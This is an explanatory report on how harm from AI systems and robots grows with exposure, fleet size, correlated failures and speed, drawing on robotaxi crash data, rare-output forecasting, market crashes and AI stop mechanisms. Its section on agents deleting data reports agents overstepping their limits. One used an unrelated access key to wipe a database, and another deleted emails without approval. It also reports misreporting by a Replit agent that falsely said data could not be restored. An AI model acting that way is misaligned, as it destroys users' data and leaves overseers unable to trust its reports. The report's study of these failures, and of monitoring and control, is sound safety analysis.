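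A count of robots would not settle the question either. Suppose a fenced robot arm runs for 20 hours a day and a technician spends ten minutes a day inside the fence, while a robot cart shares an aisle with workers for eight hours a day. People are exposed to the cart for 48 times as long. A fair comparison needs the hours people spend within reach of each kind of robot, which the records don't include.

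The numbers of deaths and injuries are uncertain too. Schoonover and colleagues note that American injury records have no standard code for robots. Layne had to search written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless", and thinks the search missed some deaths. The search terms did not include "autonomous mobile robot" or "manipulator", so the search could have missed deaths involving either kind of machine. Most of the robots in Layne's study were traditional industrial machines, so the study provides only limited evidence about AI-controlled robots.

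### Waymo's crash record

Mobility can also reduce harm, especially when a machine replaces something more dangerous. Human drivers get tired, drunk and distracted. Unlike its American competitors, Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so its cars offer the best evidence on whether AI can drive more safely.

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's finding that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo (2026) puts the difference at 841 crashes, which implies about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. The company's data also show 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

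To compare Waymo with human drivers, researchers first calculate a human crash rate from police reports and total mileage in the places where Waymo operates. They multiply this rate by Waymo's mileage to find how many crashes human drivers would have had, then compare the result with the number of crashes Waymo reported. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* covers the first 56.7 million miles and matches the human figures to Waymo's by vehicle type, road type and location.

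Crash rates are hard to compare because companies and people report different things. Until 2025 American rules required companies to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries. Some of Waymo's comparisons therefore add an estimate of the crashes people don't report. Teoh and colleagues consider this reasonable but point out that it assumes those crashes are similar to the minor ones that companies report. If the estimate is too high, Waymo's cars look safer than they are.

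Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, took the opposite approach and removed the trivial incidents from the companies' reports. They judged that people would probably have reported only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads between 2021 and 2024 to the police. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of the remaining crashes, over about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

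The two methods agree, which is good evidence that the benefit is real. The IIHS method has its own weaknesses, since it relies on subjective judgments about the driverless crashes and still uses Waymo's mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

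The comparison has other limits. Teoh and colleagues note that Waymo's cars often drove with nobody inside, so they had no occupants to injure. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so Waymo would compare less favorably with an alert driver in a new car. Deaths are too rare to compare over so few miles. The companies' reports for the IIHS study period included no fatal crashes, but American roads have only a little over one death per 100 million miles, so Waymo's 50 million miles would probably have passed without a death even at the human rate.

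The largest gap in the record is in the kinds of road it covers. Analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The IIHS study left out freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time, and Waymo has used human crash rates from surface streets for its own comparison. The record is therefore much weaker evidence about freeways, where a car has nearly seven times the energy it has at 25 mph.

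The same Fortune article reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The ban is consistent with the crash record, which barely covers the roads and conditions involved. Because the cars travel, they encounter unusual situations such as a closed freeway.

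Waymo's results also don't apply to other companies. Uber ended its self-driving program after the 2018 death in Arizona, and Cruise closed its robotaxi service after the San Francisco crash. The IIHS study attributes 50 of the more serious crashes to Cruise, but nobody can calculate a crash rate without Cruise's mileage.

### Robots on sidewalks and in other public places

Much less is known about delivery robots, because the federal order that produced the crash data covers vehicles on public roads, and there is no comparable national record for machines on sidewalks. It is reassuring that the delivery robot in the table above has less than a two-thousandth of the energy of a car on a city street, but a robot can be dangerous without much energy. If it stops in the middle of a narrow sidewalk, it can trip someone who is blind or force a wheelchair user into the road. Nobody can say how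 often this happens without records of both the incidents and the distance the robots traveled.

Humanoid robots have mostly appeared in public at staged events. In 2026 a humanoid ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. According to the Oxford Martin School article, it ran in its own lane on a track that its team had mapped in advance, with a support crew behind it. It averaged about 7 meters per second, which gave it more than 30 times the kinetic energy it would have at a walk. The run tested speed and endurance, but it hardly tested safety around bystanders because the robot had a separate lane.

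The best figure for humanoid exposure comes from Agility, which says its robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours at nine customers' sites. Those hours could be the denominator of an injury rate, but Digit robots before the new model had to stay behind barriers, so the hours include little of the close contact with people that the company now plans. A household humanoid that folds laundry also brings a heavy moving machine into a room that didn't have one, whereas Waymo's robotaxis replace human drivers, whose crashes already injure many people.

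## How does harm grow with the number of copies and users?

Harm grows with the number of copies and users in three ways. More use produces more faults, a very rare fault becomes almost certain to happen somewhere, and a shared cause can make copies all fail on the same day.

The first way harm grows is by multiplication. Rachman and colleagues give the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time but makes 10,000 movements a day, so it gets 100 of them wrong. Ten such robots would make 1,000 mistakes a day, though the harm per movement would stay the same. If each copy replaces something more dangerous, as Waymo's robotaxis seem to do on city streets, more copies can reduce overall harm.

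### How rare faults become near certain

Suppose a fault has a chance p of happening at each use. The chance that one use goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n uses in a row all go well is that number multiplied by itself n times. The rest is the chance of seeing the fault at least once:

> chance of at least one fault = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a one-in-a-million fault, the formula gives these figures:

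| Number of uses | Average number of faults | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

If a fault occurs on average once in a million uses, a million uses have a 63% chance of producing at least one fault. The chance is below 100% because some runs of a million uses contain two or three faults and others contain none.

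A developer who tries 1,000 prompts before release will almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once in a million answers, but a service that gives a billion answers a day will produce it about 1,000 times a day. Even if a model passes all 1,000 trials, its true fault rate could be as high as 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or three million faults a day at that service.

Most questions to a chatbot have practically no chance of producing dangerous instructions, but a few cleverly worded ones have a good chance. The formula assigns every use the same risk, so a useful forecast also needs an estimate of how risky those few questions are.

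### Forecasting rare behavior from small tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a model that refuses a query 9,999 times out of 10,000 would pass an ordinary test but still have a one-in-10,000 chance of giving a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They can estimate it by repeating the query many times, or calculate it for one particular answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

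The riskiest query in a set tends to get riskier as the set grows, much as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person in a village. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests a regular pattern for this growth:

> log(1 ÷ Q) = C ÷ n^k

Q is the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. The researchers find the constants C and k by fitting a line to the ten riskiest queries in the test, then extend the line to larger values of n.

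Suppose, for example, that the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-1,000,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 has a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60. The developer can therefore infer that a worrying query probably exists before seeing one.

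Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had a Claude model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions, then measured how likely other Claude models were to give one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. But the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have missed by far more than that.

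An estimate that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits one bell-shaped curve to all the test queries. The researchers also found that the chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when no single query is likely to produce one, so an attacker who keeps trying mediocre prompts may succeed without finding a good one.

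The method also worked for ordinary uses with no attacker. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions like those a company might give its assistant, and asked a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the worst set of instructions were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. However, the robot tests showed that a model's answers may not match its actions.

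These experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, far short of a service with billions of queries a day. The test queries and the queries standing in for deployment also came from the same source. Real attackers change their wording when a prompt fails, and users find new uses for a model, so a forecast could account correctly for scale and still be wrong about next month's queries. Jones and colleagues suggest running the method continuously on live traffic, which would help account for these changes.

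*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a newer way to measure rare faults. Researchers alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample from that version and correct for how much more likely it is than the original to give each answer. For instance, if the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer one time in ten, and the original is 100,000 times less likely to give it, the original's rate for that answer is one in a million. This method takes far fewer samples than waiting for the original to fail.

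OpenAI has tried a more direct approach, simulating the mix of prompts that a model will receive in use. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), this simulation "loses resolution" when events become rare enough. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that an estimate that is too low can miss a real danger, while one that is too high can lead safety staff to pursue a danger that hardly exists.

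### Small percentages of a very large number

The best-known figures on rare events across an AI system's whole user base concern users in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who show signs of a mental health crisis. It doesn't give the total number of users, but HTWorld's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a figure of 800 million a week.

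| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |

The rows overlap because one person can show several of these signs, so adding them up would count some people more than once.

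The number of weekly users has grown since then. OpenAI reported more than 900 million in February 2026 (*An update on our mental health-related work*) and more than one billion in September 2026 (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*). If the shares had stayed the same, a billion users would include 700,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million with signs of suicidal planning. However, OpenAI warned that its estimates might change substantially as its methods and users changed.

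The percentages are so small that modest errors in detection could change them a lot. Suppose only 0.02% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector found all of them but also wrongly flagged another 0.05%. OpenAI would report 0.07%, or 560,000 people, when the true number was 160,000. OpenAI acknowledges that it accepts some false alarms to find more of the real cases. The detector also misses some real cases, so the true number could instead be higher than reported.

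These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are psychotic or suicidal, and some of them will mention it to a chatbot they use every day. People in crisis may also turn to ChatGPT more than others do because it is free and available at night. To find out whether chatbots cause distress, researchers would need to follow similar people who do and don't use them, or the same people from before they started.

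In the formula for expected harm, the 1.2 million people are closer to a count of exposures than a count of faults. A fault happens when the model responds badly, for instance by agreeing with a delusion, and a good response may lead someone to call a crisis line. OpenAI's model gave acceptable responses 91% of the time in a test of conversations about self-harm and suicide. The other 9% can't be applied to the 1.2 million people, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test. Still, with this many people exposed, a response that goes badly wrong for one suicidal user in 10,000 could affect about 120 people in a week.

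### When copies fail together

Correlation between failures leaves their average number unchanged but makes the worst days much worse. For example, two fleets of 1,000 robots can both average one failure a day. In the first, each robot fails independently on 0.1% of days. In the second, a shared fault stops all 1,000 robots on 0.1% of days.

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
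| Average failures a day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Ten or more failures in a day | About once in 25,000 years | About once in 3 years |
| Failures on a bad day | A handful | 1,000 |

If a repair crew can rescue 20 robots a day, the first fleet never overwhelms it, but the second would eventually leave 980 robots stranded at the end of a day. The second fleet still looks better on almost every day, and an inspector who watched both for a year would probably see hundreds of failures in the first and none in the second.

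Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes, and even a weak link between copies makes a large difference. Statisticians measure how much a daily total varies by its variance, the square of its typical distance from the average:

> variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × r]

The correlation r between any two robots' failures ranges from 0, when the failures are independent, to 1, when the robots always fail together. If 100,000 robots each fail on 0.1% of days, there are 100 failures a day on average. That total typically varies by about 10 if the failures are independent, but by about 316 if r is only 0.01. Adding robots makes the total more predictable relative to its size, but if their failures are correlated, adding more has little further effect once the fleet is large.

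### Two robotaxi fleets that stopped

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams.

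In a filing to the state's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that some lights had failed by noon without causing its cars much trouble. Requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes later. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

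Most of the stops were only a nuisance, but SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo counted only 829 cars in the area. The higher figure probably counts stops rather than cars, since one car could stop several times.

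Each car was reasonably cautious, but together they caused trouble because they all shared one help desk. Suppose 50 remote workers can each answer one request a minute. At 40 requests a minute, nobody waits long. At 60, the queue grows by ten a minute, and after an hour 600 cars are waiting. A fairly small increase in requests can therefore turn a working safeguard into the cause of a traffic jam. We don't know how many remote workers Waymo has for each car, because its representatives declined to tell a city hearing in March 2026.

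Waymo said that it had set up these checks early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. A safeguard can therefore become less effective as a fleet grows, even if nobody changes it. Human drivers met the same dark signals that evening, but each decided when to go without waiting for a central office. Deploying more copies of a system can thus raise the chance that nobody deals with a problem in time, as well as the number of exposures.

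A stoppage in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026, was closer to a case of a single shared fault. Firstpost reports that it affected at least 100 robotaxis operated by the technology company Baidu and left many of them stuck in the middle of roads. The police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says the cars stopped where they were because they had lost contact with the company's cloud platform. The article puts the number of cars at 80 to 100 and describes several rear-end collisions and a passenger who was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours.

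One failure in the cloud could stop a whole fleet of cars, and even one car stopping in traffic can be dangerous. A draft Chinese national standard would require cars to handle a lost connection by themselves. That would remove this shared cause of failure, though the cars would still share their software.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. Researchers who study it doubt that AI systems fail independently, even when companies buy them from different developers.

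According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed mathematically in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than less accurate but independent judgments would. In a hiring example with invented numbers, five firms each have a recruiter who wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If the recruiters' mistakes are independent, all five reject the same good applicant only about 0.03% of the time (0.2 multiplied by itself five times). If the firms all switch to one screening program that wrongly rejects 10%, each firm halves its error rate, but 10% of good applicants can't get a job at any of them.

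Bommasani and colleagues (2022) proposed that sharing components is enough to cause this kind of systemic exclusion. Two systems sold by different companies might give similar results because they were built on the same underlying model or learned from the same data.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer. In one set of results, covering 71 models, the two models' answers matched 60% of the time, while random picks among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. In another set, with 349 models and more answer choices, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

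Models from the same company agreed more often on their mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

Random picking is too low a baseline, because both people and models are more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the pattern. If the key is wrong, good models will agree on the correct answer and the study will count it as a shared error. This would affect the best models most, since they make fewer real mistakes. The agreement is real, but its size probably overstates how much the models share a flaw.

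Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank resumes, about 20% got no interview. If all the firms used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none. Some of these rejections are fair, because even perfect recruiters would agree that some applicants don't suit the job.

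These numbers may overstate the damage from monoculture. Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Peng and Garg that applicants may benefit on average, because firms still have the same number of jobs to fill and applicants whom every firm wants can choose the job they like best. Applicants whom every firm rejects don't share in that benefit, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* notes that Peng and Garg also found more variable outcomes for high-risk individuals.

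Models also make correlated errors when predicting real events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were later known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods as causes. But sensible forecasters are all wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens, so some of this correlation would appear among independent human experts too.

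All this weakens the common safeguard of having one model check another's work. If two models each make a mistake on 10% of cases and the mistakes are independent, both fail on only 1%. If they tend to fail on the same cases, the second model catches far fewer of the first one's mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. The researchers recommend checking each judge against answers already known to be right.

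### Finding and fixing faults faster

A large deployment also has an advantage, because it reveals rare faults sooner. If the home robot in the earlier example had a one-in-a-million chance of a fault at each close pass, one robot making 500 passes a day would take about five and a half years, on average, to show the fault. A fleet of 10,000 would show it about five times a day.

Suppose engineers notice the fault after five cases and need ten days to fix it in every robot. A fleet of 100 robots would take about 100 days to produce five cases, and would have about 5.5 by the time the fix was complete. The fleet of 10,000 would have about 55. The larger fleet does ten times as much harm in total but only a tenth as much per robot. About 50 of its 55 cases happen while engineers are fixing the fault, so the speed of the fix matters more as a fleet grows.

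An update to ChatGPT's main model is an example of a correction on this scale. OpenAI estimates that it reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80% across several kinds of mental health conversation. Nobody could retrain hundreds of thousands of human counselors so quickly. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and the clinicians who judged responses for the company agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. But Transluce, an outside research group, found a similar trend when it simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of AI models. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide.

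Waymo also changed its whole fleet after the power cut. Its cars now receive information about regional blackouts, so they need to ask for help less often, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals alerts its staff. These changes should help in the next blackout, but The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep running into new situations as the company expands to 15 American cities and beyond. As the fleet grows, new faults appear while engineers are still correcting earlier ones.

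The advantage also depends on someone noticing the fault. A stalled car is hard to miss, but a developer may never learn that its chatbot is slowly deepening a user's delusion, however many users it has. An update that reaches every copy can also spread a new fault as easily as it removes an old one. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it flattered users too much.

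## What happens when a system acts faster than people can check it?

If a system acts faster than people can check it, a fault can do its harm before anyone steps in, even when someone is watching. Human oversight prevents harm only if this condition holds:

> time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect < time from fault to harm

If a car is traveling at 15 meters a second (34 mph) and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car covers 22.5 meters before braking begins. Firm braking then takes about another 16 meters. If a child steps out 30 meters ahead, the car hits the child, although it could have stopped in time if the driver had braked immediately.

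Other harms build up gradually, as when a faulty program keeps sending bad payments. Stopping the system late still limits the damage, which is roughly the loss per second multiplied by the delay.

### How long drivers take to resume control

The best measurements of how quickly people react to automation come from cars that drive themselves until they meet something they can't handle, then signal the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these handovers and measures takeover time from the car's signal to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Across 520 cases from earlier research, the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. At 15 meters a second, a car travels 41 meters in the average time and almost 300 meters in the longest.

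Drivers were faster in another set of 1,143 cases from four car manufacturers, averaging 1.14 seconds. Some of them may have been test drivers who expected trouble. Someone watching a video is likely to take longer.

A system designed around the average driver would fail many people, because some drivers take far longer to respond than others. Many experiments give drivers seven seconds of warning, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this is too short for most drivers in real conditions. Suggested times range from 5 to 15 seconds. But drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm and ignore it.

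A driver who has started to move the wheel may not yet be fully in control. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* splits 540 takeovers from automated driving into two steps. Drivers took between 1.95 and 5.55 seconds to react and press a button, then between 0.05 and 21.2 seconds more to regain control of the car. On average, the two steps together took seven seconds.

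Some real cars give much less warning than that. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars signaled the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane. That is shorter than the fastest average in Liang and colleagues' review. A driver could prevent the accident only by watching the road all along and acting before the warning.

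### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

Financial markets handed routine decisions to fast software long before AI agents existed, and regulators have reconstructed two of the resulting failures in detail.

On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the Flash Crash. The regulators' joint findings, in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, trace much of the fall to one large investor. At 2:32 p.m. the investor started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the same investor had once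 taken more than five hours to sell a similar amount.

The last part of the fall was too fast for any person to interrupt. Duffy (2010), then executive chairman of the exchange operator CME Group, told the US Senate that the futures price dropped 12.75 points, or a little over 1%, in about half a second. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. According to CME Group (2010), the pause gave traders time to enter new orders, and the market rallied.

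Futures prices began to recover as soon as trading resumed, which supports CME Group's account, though the company has an interest in crediting its own safeguard. The pause did not cover individual shares, and many of them kept falling. The regulators found that more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share. Exchanges later canceled these trades, which undid much of the harm.

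On August 1, 2012, order-routing software at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, made 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm could not cancel most of the mistaken trades and lost over $460 million, or about $170,000 a second.

The causes had built up over nine years, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight stopped using one of the router's functions in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter that stopped this function once an order was complete, and never retested the function. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code that reused the old function's on-switch, and a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. When trading opened, orders that reached the eighth server switched on the old function, which kept buying and selling because the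 counter no longer stopped it.

Senior staff at Knight saw unusual positions building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool lagged, didn't display the firm's limits and couldn't stop orders. They also couldn't easily tell where the positions were coming from. The router kept trading while they looked for the fault. One attempted repair removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then ran the old function too.

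The main problem was therefore the time Knight took to decide, which was longer because it tried to diagnose the fault before stopping the router. An automatic limit would not have needed a diagnosis. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that was collecting the unwanted shares, but had not connected it to the router. The firm accumulated about $6.65 billion in purchases and short sales, so at the average rate it would have passed the limit in roughly one second.

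Knight also had nearly an hour and a half to act before the market opened. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC (2013) fined the firm $12 million for inadequate controls.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems with two properties will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts interact in complex ways that operators can't foresee or understand at the time, and they are tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads quickly to the next with little slack in between. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff can take a few days to sort out a mix-up over exam rooms. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while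 a nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled.

Speed tightens coupling because it removes the time people need to work out what is happening. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies the theory to AI and argues that giving AI a broader role also makes a system harder to understand. More safeguards don't necessarily help, since each one is another part that can fail or mislead. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, conflicting readings from two pressure gauges further confused the operators.

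Perrow's critics point to organizations that run dangerous, complex systems for decades with very few accidents. High reliability theorists attribute this record to constant training, backup systems, a culture of reporting problems, and letting the people closest to a problem act without waiting for permission. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile this theory with Perrow's. An accident may be inevitable given enough time, but that hardly matters if the system would be retired first. The danger grows when a good record makes people complacent and daily practice drifts from the written rules.

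The Flash Crash fits Perrow's theory well, because the selling program and the high-speed traders each did what their owners intended, and the collapse came from how they interacted. Knight's failure was fast and confusing, but high reliability theory explains it better than Perrow's does, because a second technician checking the eight servers would probably have prevented it.

Perrow's theory is also hard to disprove. If a complex system runs for 30 years without an accident, a supporter can always say that one is still coming. The theory is more useful for finding where a system lacks slack than for predicting accidents.

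### AI agents that delete data

The same problem arises in ordinary offices that use AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little human direction. In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of the software company PocketOS, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's main database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment when it had a problem with its login details. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to send a single delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Railway later recovered the data.

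In February 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw began deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. She had told it to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but her inbox was so large that the software had to condense its record of the conversation and lost her instruction. Yue noticed the deletions and decided to stop the agent within moments, but the orders she sent from her phone had no effect, and she had to run to her computer to shut it down.

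In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. All three accounts became public because the users posted them, so they don't show how often agents delete data.

### What can happen in 35 seconds

OpenAI has built a faster way to stop models in its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, 2026, sets out the company's safeguards from training to public release.

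Each time a job asks the model for more output, the system checks whether the job still has permission to run. This check may use a permission stored a short time earlier, so a job can keep running briefly after its permission is withdrawn, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

The 35 seconds for stopping a job don't include the time it takes to notice a problem. OpenAI shortens that time by having other models monitor the work and pause a job themselves if the risk seems high enough. Jobs also stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

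The table compares 35 seconds with the trading and deletion cases and with two hypothetical data thefts over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

| Event | Duration | Effect of a stop after 35 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Final drop in futures prices in the Flash Crash | 0.5 seconds | Too late |
| Theft of a 10-gigabyte customer database | 8 seconds | Too late |
| Deletion of PocketOS's data | 9 seconds | Too late |
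| Theft of a 1-terabyte AI model | 13 minutes | Prevents over 95% of the copying |
| Knight's faulty trading | 45 minutes | Limits the loss to about $6 million at the average rate |

A 35-second stop is therefore useful against long tasks, such as copying a large model or working through a company's network step by step, but it does little against a single destructive command. Blocking a model's output also doesn't cancel a command it has already sent, so a deletion script could keep running after the model has stopped.

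Control Room covers research jobs, while the deletions above involved agents that customers were using. OpenAI says it has separate ways to shut down its public services.

If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, it refuses all requests until it is working again. This removes one way around the stop, but also makes every research job depend on a single system, the kind of tight coupling that worried Perrow. That is reasonable in a laboratory, where an interrupted job mostly wastes time and money. The same design would be dangerous in a robotaxi, as the stoppage in Wuhan showed.

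### Face recognition in real time

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, treats police face recognition more strictly when it works in real time. It generally bans police from using live cameras to identify passers-by in public places. The exceptions include finding missing people, preventing imminent threats to life and locating suspects in certain serious crimes, and police normally need permission from a court or independent authority first. The Act classes searches of recorded footage as high-risk, and police may carry them out under certain conditions.

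According to the Act's preamble, one reason for the stricter rule is "the immediacy of the impact and the limited opportunities for further checks". The preamble also mentions that people may feel under constant surveillance and avoid protests.

Suppose a live system scans 50,000 people at a stadium and wrongly flags one in 1,000. Police then get 50 false matches in an evening, and an officer may have less than a minute to check each one before the person disappears into the crowd. A detective who gets the same match from a recording has days to check where the person was. The Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays, so police can't avoid the ban by holding the footage for a few minutes.

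Having more time to check a system's output helps only if someone checks it. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft that had taken place 15 months earlier, after software wrongly matched an old driver's license photo of him to security footage. Detectives had months to check whether he had been near the shop. The case suggests that searches of recorded footage need enforced checks too, though it doesn't undermine the EU's argument about live cameras.

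### When speed prevents harm

Automatic emergency braking prevents harm because it doesn't wait for a person. The car detects an obstacle and brakes if the driver hasn't. If the car is traveling at 15 meters a second and the system takes 0.2 seconds to react, the car travels 3 meters before braking begins, compared with 22.5 meters for the driver in the earlier example.

In a 2017 study, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS, the insurers' research group, compared police-reported crashes of American cars with and without crash-prevention systems. Cars that only warned the driver had 27% fewer crashes into the vehicle in front. Cars that also braked automatically had 50% fewer, and 56% fewer that caused injuries. Automatic braking therefore prevented many crashes that a warning alone did not. Some of the benefit may come from careful drivers being more likely to buy safety equipment, but that would affect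 the results for both kinds of system.

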